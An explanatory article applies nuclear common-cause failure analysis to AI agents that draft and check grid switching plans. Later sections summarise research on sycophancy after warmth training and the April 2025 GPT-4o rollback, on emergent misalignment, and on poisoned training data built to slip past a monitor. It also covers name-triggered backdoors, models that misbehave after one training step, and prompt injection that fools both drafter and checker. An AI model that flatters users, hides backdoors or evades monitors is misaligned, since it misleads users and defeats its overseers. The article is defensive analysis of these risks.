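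Engineers can estimate beta from maintenance records. If 10 of 100 recorded channel failures came from causes that also disabled the backup, beta is about 10%. But reliable equipment seldom fails, and shared failures are rarer still, so one plant may have too few to give a good estimate. Engineers also use checklists to score a design on factors such as physical separation, diversity, testing and staff training. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for logic equipment, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. The 10% in the example is the figure for sensors with a poor score.

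*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same model to AI agents that audit other agents. It assumes that 90% of an auditor's misses come from shared causes when the auditor and the agent it checks are from the same model family. This figure is illustrative, not measured. If it applied to the two channels above, both would fail together with probability 0.009, so the second channel would remove only a tenth of the risk.

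### Why engineers want different designs

Duplication works well against random faults, such as a worn-out relay in one channel, but does little against a design error, because both copies contain the error and will fail in the same circumstances. For example, two copies of an agent that mishandles the hour when the clocks go back could check each other's switching plans and both miss the problem.

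Designers can reduce shared errors by buying equipment from different manufacturers or by detecting the same emergency in different ways. For example, a loss of cooling may both reduce water flow and raise the temperature, so a design error in the flow sensors need not affect the temperature channels. Criterion 26 applies the same idea to controlling the chain reaction, requiring two independent systems with different design principles. One must use control rods. In many reactors, the other changes the amount of neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water.

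Different designs can still fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone to handle, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places. An error in the specification could also end up in every version.

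Under a 2022 policy, the NRC accepts measures other than diversity if the applicant can show that they are adequate. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adopting a newer edition of IEEE 603 with a clause on common-cause failure, which the 1991 edition lacks. Designers would have to address shared causes that could defeat a safety function, but the proposal does not prescribe a method.

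### What separation costs

Separate systems need more sensors, cables, power supplies and space, and staff have to test and maintain all of it. Diversity adds a second set of spare parts and a second design for technicians to learn, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes.

Extra channels can also cause unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given period, and the channels are independent. If a plant has two channels and either can trigger a shutdown, the chance of an unnecessary one is about 2%. If it has four and requires alarms from two, the chance falls to about 0.06%, but the plant has to buy and maintain twice as many channels.

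Strict separation may not be worth this expense where the risk is small. NRC guidance on research reactors and similar facilities assumes that most of them pose an acceptably small risk to the public without a separate protection system, though high-power test reactors may need one.

Some of the NRC's current leaders think the rules for power reactors are too rigid as well. In July 2026 the commission proposed letting applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria within a licence application, without requesting a separate exemption, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports. Chairman Ho Nieh said the wider package would remove "unnecessary conservatism", and the commission expects it to reduce costs and uncertainty. Applicants would still have to show that the public was adequately protected. Nieh aimed to have the commission review a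 final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

Separation also deprives operators and engineers of useful information. Operators want to see the protection system's readings, and engineers can use them to spot a drifting sensor before it fails. Aviation had a similar problem with separate autopilots and autothrottles.

### One-way connections

A one-way connection recovers much of this information. The protection system sends its readings out, and nothing can come back through it. With an optical fibre, for instance, engineers can put a light source at the protection end and only a detector at the other. A flood of traffic on the receiving network, like the one at Browns Ferry, then cannot reach the protection computer through that link.

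Regulators treat such links more leniently. An early NRC draft exempted simple one-way connections from the rest of its section on communication if they met all the conditions for that category and the safety divisions did not communicate with one another. The NRC has since made the final version, *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), part of its main guidance on computers in safety systems, which it revised in July 2023.

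Messages sent into a safety system must meet stricter conditions. Another NRC draft called for a format fixed in advance, with the same kind of information in the same position in every message. The receiving computer would have to store incoming data in memory locations reserved for it and process it without interfering with any channel's safety function.

These precautions limit the damage a message can do, but they cannot guarantee that its contents are correct. An NRC-sponsored study of links into safety systems distinguishes lost messages from messages that look valid but are wrong. A fixed format can exclude a sentence where a temperature should be, but it still allows a reading of 280 degrees when the true temperature is 320.

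A grid operator could use a one-way link to send breaker positions from its operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, to an AI agent elsewhere. The agent could then draft a switching plan without being able to send commands to the breakers. To use the plan, a dispatcher would have to read it and enter the steps by hand. This creates the return path that the link was supposed to rule out, so the protection depends on how carefully the dispatcher checks the plan.

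## Whether different AI models fail independently

A dispatcher needs time to check a switching plan line by line, but a second AI could do it in seconds. A utility could also keep a second AI in reserve to take over when the first fails. In both roles, the second AI helps only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. Software engineers have tested this assumption since the 1980s, initially on programs written by people and more recently on programs written by AI.

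### The launch experiment of 1986 and its repeat

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. They ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and found that the programs did not fail independently.

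*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used five coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, which ran 23 models between them. Each pairing of agent and model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 combinations. All worked from the original specification, which describes 15 geometric conditions and how to combine them into a decision. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the main test, and 48 programs did. Of the 21 rejected combinations, 12 never delivered the required program and five delivered one that crashed immediately.

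The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Twenty-seven programs made no mistakes, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. From the individual failure rates, the researchers calculated that two or more programs would fail on the same input 115.36 times if their failures were independent. The actual number was 429, which is 29.20 standard deviations above the prediction. Knight and Leveson's test rejects independence beyond about 2.6 standard deviations.

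Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. Among programs that failed at least once, this happened in 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

Most of the shared failures come from two difficult conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is met when three radar points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) are almost in a line. They fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. If the radius limit is 2, a program with this bug wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

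Conditions 3 and 10 are ambiguous because the specification does not settle which of two angles a program should compare with a limit. The choices are mathematically equivalent, but the specification's tolerance for rounding makes them give different answers very close to the limit. Programs written with one of the Gemini models used a different angle from the reference program, so their answers counted as failures, although the fault arguably lies in the specification. Similarly, if one agent drafted a plan from a utility's written switching procedure and another checked the plan against that procedure, both might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the plan would pass the check.

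### How much voting helps

Programs that share some failures can still be worth combining. Ron and colleagues took all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and had each group vote. On average, a single program failed on 387.44 inputs and a group of three on 130.99. The vote was never wrong in 11,844 groups, or 68%, while 56% of the single programs never failed. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

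The failures that remained after voting appear to come from one shared bug. The results are close to what we would see if 18 programs failed on largely the same 419 inputs. In that case, a group would fail if it contained at least two of those 18 programs. That is true of 5,406 groups, and 5,452 groups failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have got fewer than one of the million inputs wrong. Voting cut failures by about two-thirds, but would have cut them by more than 99% if they had been independent.

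That experiment used a single specification, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The programs' failures overlapped most on inputs at the limits of what a problem permits, such as the largest allowed values. This is discouraging for safety checks, which matter most in unusual conditions.

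Voting does even less for some questions of judgement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two judges' errors, which would be 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, it is

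*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, nine judges count as only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could count as more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas Kohli estimated that independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if they failed independently. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, who were themselves divided on some questions. But the difficulty of the questions explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

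### Same weights or only similar training

Two copies of one model have more in common than two models from different suppliers. Suppliers train their models on overlapping collections of public text, so separately trained models can pick up the same misconceptions. Their weights still differ, however, and an input that misleads one may not mislead the other. Copies of one model have the same weights, so given the same input, they assign the same probabilities to each possible next word. Their answers differ only because the software picks at random among the likely words. Running one model several times can therefore expose a mistake it makes occasionally, but not one it makes nearly every time.

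Nogueira and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When all five voting programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A utility would therefore gain little by telling a second copy of its agent "you are a sceptical safety reviewer".

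*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An attacker can exploit this, because a prompt injection that fools the copy drafting a switching plan will probably also fool the copy checking it if both read the same planted text. Any fault that later training adds to the shared weights also reaches every copy.

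Two suppliers may further train the same published model, or train their own models on the outputs of the same stronger model. A customer who buys a checker from a second company may therefore get less independence than they expected.

The reliability of each model matters as well as its independence. In the same experiment, groups of five programs from a single model were more reliable than mixed groups, at 0.94 against 0.91. This is probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, so they accounted for more of the single-model groups. Replacing a strong checker with a weak one from another supplier could therefore make the system less reliable.

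### Why adding checkers stops helping

A safety check does not have to take a vote. If any one of several checkers can stop a plan, an error gets through only when all of them miss it, although each extra checker also adds false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the benefit with a common-shock model, which they adapt from the beta factor that nuclear engineers use. For each error, there is a probability *γ* (gamma) that something the checkers share with the agent makes every one of them miss it. Otherwise, each checker misses it independently with probability *q*. With *k* checkers, the probability that the error escapes is

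*P* = *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ.

Adding checkers shrinks *q*ᵏ towards zero but leaves *γ* unchanged, so *P* never falls below *γ*.

Suppose each checker misses 10% of the errors in switching plans, and 90% of those misses have a shared cause. Then *γ* is 0.09 and *q* is about 0.011. Out of 1,000 errors, 100 get past one checker, about 90.1 get past two, and 90 get past a hundred. Only 10 would get past two equally good checkers that were completely independent.

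The 90% is the unmeasured figure that Ghanem and Al-Bander assume for a shared model family. Their model gives these limits when each checker misses 10% of errors:

| What the checkers are | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Errors that escape any number of checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version, tools and hosting as the agent | 90% | 9.0% |
| Different version, with some shared tools or hosting | 70% | 7.0% |
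| Different supplier, model family and tools | 46% | 4.6% |
| Models from several suppliers plus a program with fixed rules | 5% | 0.5% |

The 46% has some basis in data, since it comes from the nine-judge panel, but those judges classified sentences rather than looking for faults in an agent's work. The 5% is the top of the range that IEC 61508 gives for logic equipment.

The fixed-rule program in the last row might reject any plan that puts voltage on a line marked as under repair. It has no trained weights, so it has none in common with the agent. But it catches only the errors its programmers thought of. If it reads breaker positions from the same faulty record as the agent, it will also repeat the agent's mistake.

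The hard floor may be too pessimistic. Perhaps some errors are harder to spot than others, but none is certain to defeat every checker. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the two possibilities using the 46% figure. In both models, one checker misses 10% of errors and two together miss about 4.9%. Nine checkers miss 4.64% in the common-shock model but only 0.94% in the varying-difficulty model, which has no floor. Tests on pairs of checkers cannot distinguish between the models, so a utility deciding whether a fifth checker is worth buying has to test at least three together.

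The economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar floor on risk in finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model a fleet of agents built on one underlying model and find that adding agents does not reduce the shared risk. Because monitoring cannot remove that shared risk, they recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative too.

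### Measuring independence between two roles

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring independence directly for each pair of roles, such as an agent that drafts plans and an agent that checks them. The coincident-failure ratio compares how often flawed work gets past the checker with how often it would if the two were independent:

ratio = (share of all plans that are flawed and pass the check) / (share of plans that are flawed × checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere)

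Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 plans and experts find that 50 are flawed. The checker passes 20 of those 50, so 2% of all plans are flawed and get through. The experts also plant errors in other plans, and the checker misses 10% of them. If the checker's failures were independent of the agent's, only 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, of all plans would be flawed and get through. The actual rate is four times as high because the checker misses 40% of the agent's errors but only 10% of the planted ones.

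A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. A ratio below 1 means the checker is unusually good at catching this particular agent's errors. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error, since it can differ between them, and repeating the test whenever either model changes.

The ratio's accuracy depends on the test used to measure it. With 50 flawed plans and an observed miss rate of 40%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 28% and 54%. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's own. If the experts plant obvious ones, the ratio will be high even for a checker that shares nothing with the agent. Ghanem defines the ratio but reports no measurements of it.

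The same test works for human checkers. A dispatcher who sees the AI checker's approval before reading the plan may go along with it, and then the two checks are no longer independent. Ghanem suggests having people record their own judgement first and predicts that this would lower the ratio, but nobody has yet tested that prediction directly.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

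If models from different suppliers grow more alike as they improve, a checker that is fairly independent today may be less so after a few updates. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Models in the more capable bands made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and also found that more accurate models agreed more often.

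Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar trend in simulated trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder was more similar between more capable models. This is weaker evidence about errors, because two models can make similar trades without either being wrong, and seven models give only 21 pairs to compare.

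Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming tests, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways and weaker models tended to fail on the same tests as one another. They suggest that weaker models fall back on generic solutions. The type of task may explain the different results, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and one of them may be plausible enough to mislead even a strong model. None of these studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026, so the trend among current models is unknown.

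Correlations between the same two suppliers' models also vary widely between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. A utility that knew only the suppliers could not have predicted which figure would apply to switching plans.

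A pair of models can become safer even as their mistakes become more similar, because better models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose each model's miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of misses with a common cause rises from 46% to 90%. The chance that both miss an error still falls, from about 4.9% to 0.9%. But the second model now adds very little, since it only lowers the chance of a miss from 1% to 0.9%.

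### Keeping several model families

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, gives two reasons why a fault at one supplier need not affect everyone who depends on it. First, suppliers maintain several model families with different weaknesses, such as fast lightweight models and slower reasoning models. Second, most application developers keep a backup ready with another supplier. This matters because, by the report's count, three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments.

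The evidence is mixed on whether a second model family from the same supplier fails independently of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared errors between models from one developer, whereas Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared supplier once they accounted for capability. A backup from another company is unaffected by a bad update to the first company's weights, but it still has the weaknesses common to the technology. Trout and colleagues list both prompt injections that could spread between agents and attacks that work on many suppliers' models, though so far these have appeared only in research demonstrations.

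A backup held in reserve also needs something to trigger it. If the main model stops responding, software can detect that and activate the backup within seconds. But if the main model returns a well-formed switching plan with one wrong breaker in it, that software won't detect a failure, and the backup will stay idle unless something else catches the error.

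## Training a shared model for one role and changing it in another

Suppliers keep training their models after release, often to improve them for one kind of customer, and the change affects every job that runs on the new weights. A model can therefore list the wrong breaker in a switching plan because of training that had nothing to do with switching.

Training that changes how a language model writes to the man at home can also change how it writes to the dispatcher, because the model doesn't have one region for groceries and another for switching plans. Partitioned aircraft software doesn't have this problem, since engineers can rewrite the maintenance log software without changing the code for pitch control.

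Engineers usually train a model for a role by fine-tuning it. They adjust an existing model's weights until it imitates examples of the behaviour they want, using anything from a few dozen to many thousands of examples.

### Warmer models made more mistakes

A supplier selling an agent to elderly people who live alone would probably want it to sound kind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how training models to sound warmer affects their accuracy. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. They instructed it to reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every factual detail the same (the instructions are printed in the study's first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*,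 2025). They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the test questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst combinations of model and question, since none of these averages reaches 10.

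The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6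 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A supplier that relied on those standard tests would have approved most of the warm models.

A dispatcher needs an agent that will tell her when she is wrong. Suppose she writes that she is having a miserable night and that the plan can skip isolating line 12 because it is already dead. If the line is live, the agent has to say so. In that case, her message combines a mistaken belief with an emotion, the combination that produced the widest gap in the table.

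The study does not show that a warm agent would approve her plan. The models answered general questions without tools or documents to check, and an agent that can look up the state of line 12 has less reason to rely on her account. The models also date from 2024, and commercial suppliers may use more sophisticated training than a single round of fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about whether warmth is to blame. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on nearly ten times as many conversations from the same public collection, and included a version that kept the original replies. That version also got worse, with Llama's score on school mathematics problems falling from 39% to 25% and DeepSeek's from 82% to 55%. They attribute much of the decline to the difference between long, chatty training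 conversations and short factual test questions. When they trained on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests, most of the large losses disappeared.

Even then, warmth seems to have done some harm. One test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. Llama scored 50% before training, 42% after training with a tone suited to each task, and 27% after training with a warm tone throughout. The warm version also scored lowest for the other two models. The dispatcher depends on a similar ability to stay consistent under pressure.

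Shi and colleagues' explanation is no more reassuring for a pooled agent than the original one. If they are right, a supplier could make the agent worse at grid work by training it on household conversations, whatever their tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change of this sort reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began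 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it without any test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

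With a pooled agent, the same kind of feedback would let household users influence the weights that a control room depends on, just by repeatedly approving the answers they liked. They would not need to attack anything or have access to the grid operator's account. The episode is weaker evidence about damage to technical work, because the problems OpenAI describes arose in conversations about feelings and personal decisions. Both versions of the model might have produced the same switching plan.

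### How narrow training can have broad effects

Warmth is a general trait, so it is not very surprising that training for it affects many kinds of answers, but training on a much narrower task can also have broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to recommend crimes and claim that AI should enslave humans when answering questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

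Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalizes from the apparent intention behind the examples. A model that learns to put flaws in people's code without telling them may be learning to act like someone who wants to harm them.

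Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, which is closer to what a care agent might learn from. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists demonstrations across many model families and training methods, and notes that the measured rate depends on the data, model and training setup. Most of the training sets were at least partly artificial, so it is less clear how often a supplier would cause the effect by accident.

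This may be partly because general harmfulness is easier to learn than harmfulness in one subject. Soligo (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn the narrow version, but the general one fits the training examples better and persists after small changes to the weights. To get the narrow version, the researchers had to penalize the model for drifting from its original answers.

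Training a model for ordinary, even desirable, traits also changes its other traits. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time, using prompts as well as training, and measured how the others changed. On average, the other traits shifted by about a quarter as much as the target. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, models fine-tuned to be more cooperative also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

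These side effects are hard to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the results of fine-tuning. Results from the same training on other models were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.71.

A supplier cannot count on good habits carrying over from one role to another either. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), researchers trained models to be cautious in decisions about money. The Gemma models also became much more cautious with computing time, but the effect was weaker in decisions about saving lives. An agent that has learned to be careful with a pensioner's savings may therefore be less careful with a repair crew's safety.

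### Poisoned data that passes inspection

Nobody in the examples so far was trying to sabotage a shared model, but an attacker could do so by planting poisoned training data, meaning examples chosen to teach the model a bad behaviour. Suppliers screen training data for such examples, often using another model. Poisoning an agent's memory is a different attack because it doesn't change the model's weights.

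Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested how well such screening works. They asked a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after many practice attempts against the monitor, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The result shows that training data can look harmless to a monitor and still misalign a model, although the test deliberately favoured the attacker and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

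An inspector might instead train a small model on each batch of data and test the result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that this can fail too, because a batch that has no effect alone can become harmful when mixed with clean data. In their simplest demonstration, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists still answered everyone in English. But when the researchers mixed in many ordinary lists written for other users, the second model answered Michael in German up to 72% of the time, and everyone else in English. It had acquired a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

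Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Every example in the first batch has both the name Michael and the task of writing numbers, so training can't separate their effects and links the German mainly to the task. The ordinary lists show that the task doesn't call for German, so training then links the German to the name.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on a task, under an instruction that encouraged cheating. When they then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction, 6.7% of its answers were harmful. Adding clean examples to the training raised that figure to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed at about 4%. This complicates one remedy for emergent misalignment, since earlier experiments had reduced it by mixing in harmless examples.

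A pooled agent's training data would come from many customers. A batch from one role could pass every check, yet give the model a hidden behaviour once the supplier adds similar data from another role. Clarke and colleagues also warn about merging specialist models by training a new model on all their outputs. If the care specialist has a bad trait, the merged model might show it only in conversations about care, and tests on other subjects would miss it. Their language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

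### Keeping a change inside one role

The simplest precaution is not to train the shared model for a role. A supplier can instead ask for a warm tone in the care agent's standing instructions and leave the weights unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. Qwen-32b's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated mistaken beliefs, but with this approach only the care agent would be affected.

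If instructions aren't enough, the supplier can fine-tune a separate full copy of the weights for each role. Warmth training then changes only the care copy. Each copy still has the original model's weaknesses, and the supplier has to store, serve and test both copies. The separation ends if the supplier later merges them.

A cheaper option is to train a small set of add-on weights for each role, called an adapter. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the supplier leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

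*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. A server can keep one copy of *W* in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer.

An adapter's size is a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behavior. Four of the five warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study used rank-8 adapters, and Betley and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. The grid operator is protected because its requests run without the care adapter. But the two roles still share *W* and the software that chooses the adapter, so a mistake in that software could give the dispatcher the care agent.

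Suppliers can also try to limit how far the effects of training spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that training more gently or for less time mostly weakened the intended behaviour and its side effects together. When they trained only the later layers of a model, it still learned unsafe behaviour in the subject it was trained on but showed less of it in other subjects. Some still spread, so this method is no substitute for separate weights.

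### Freezing a version for critical work

A grid operator could also refuse updates and keep using a version it has already tested. In April 2025, an operator that spent a week testing the new GPT-4o before adopting it would never have used the flattering version, because OpenAI withdrew it before the week was over. Freezing a version doesn't separate the roles, though, because the weights still reflect any earlier household training. The operator also depends on the supplier to keep the old version running unless it holds its own copy.

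The main drawback of freezing a version is that security fixes arrive late. Suppose researchers publish a new prompt injection that works on the frozen version. The supplier trains the next version to resist it, but attackers can still use it against the operator until the operator adopts that version. If the supplier releases a fix every 30 days and the operator tests each one for 42 days, the operator is always missing the latest one or two fixes, and its version is 42 to 72 days old.

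The operator can't shorten the delay by assuming that a small patch needs only a small test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no test of a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after further training. As a toy example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn. A model with weights of 2 and 3 gives the same output for every input as one with weights of 60 and 0.1, because both multiply the input by 6. But a training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. For an input of 1, a step that lowers the first model's weights to 1.97 and 2.98 reduces its output from 6 to 5.87. The same step lowers the second model's weights to 59.999 and −0.5, and its output drops from 6 to about −30.

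Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved after a single harmless training step. They trained the models to do this, so the result shows that such models can exist, but not that they are common. That possibility means the operator has to test a patched version as a new one.

Some fixes don't change the weights. The supplier can add a filter for known attacks, and the operator can remove a permission the agent doesn't need. Both are faster to test than a new model, though a filter stops only the attacks it detects. In April 2025, OpenAI released a change to the standing instructions before it started restoring the old weights.

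### Testing every role before a release

A regression test repeats old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. The supplier of a shared model would need to run one for every role before each release, including roles the update was not meant to affect. Testing can only reveal problems and leaves all the roles dependent on the same model, so its value depends on which questions the testers ask.

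The tests for grid work should include messages from dispatchers who are upset and mistaken, since ordinary questions would have understated the effect of warmth training. They should also imitate the style of other roles' training data, because Betley and colleagues found that the model trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in a code format. The tests may still miss a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger, because the testers don't know the trigger.

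Showing that an error is rare takes many tests. If an agent drafts *n* plans without a dangerous mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred plans without a dangerous mistake therefore support a claim of less than 1%. To show that fewer than one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, testers would need about 30,000 plans without a dangerous mistake, and they would have to repeat the tests after the next update.

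The supplier also has to decide what to do when the results conflict. Suppose an update makes the care agent better at noticing a medical emergency but makes the grid agent more likely to accept a dispatcher's error. If both roles use one set of weights, the supplier must either withhold an improvement that could save the man's life or put the repair crew at greater risk. If each role has its own adapter, the supplier can release the update for care alone.

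## Shared servers: the October 2025 cloud outage and interference between users

Separate adapters keep the care agent's training from affecting the grid agent, but the supplier may still run both on the same servers. If those servers fail, both agents stop. Even when the servers work normally, a rush of household requests can delay the dispatcher's switching plan or change what it contains.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 shows that many unrelated services can fail together. AWS rents computers, storage and databases to other organisations, including AI companies. AWS traced the failure to a bug in ordinary automation software, not to an AI agent. A security expert told reporters there was no indication of a cyberattack, according to Associated Press' *What to know about the Amazon Web Services outage* (2025).

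### How one empty record stopped a region

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the name of an online service into the numerical addresses of its machines. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and other AWS services depend on. The set of machines running it in Northern Virginia changes constantly, so software keeps its DNS record up to date. One program draws up plans listing the current machines, and three copies of a second program, the enactor, install the plans. The copies run in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

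That night, one enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second enactor installed a much newer plan. The slow enactor then overwrote that plan with its old one, which the second enactor deleted while clearing out old plans. This emptied the record and left the system in a state that no enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The three enactors ran independently but wrote to the same record, and the fault could not have occurred with only one enactor.

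The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had restored it by 2:25 a.m. Disruption continued for almost twelve more hours because of the backlog that had built up.

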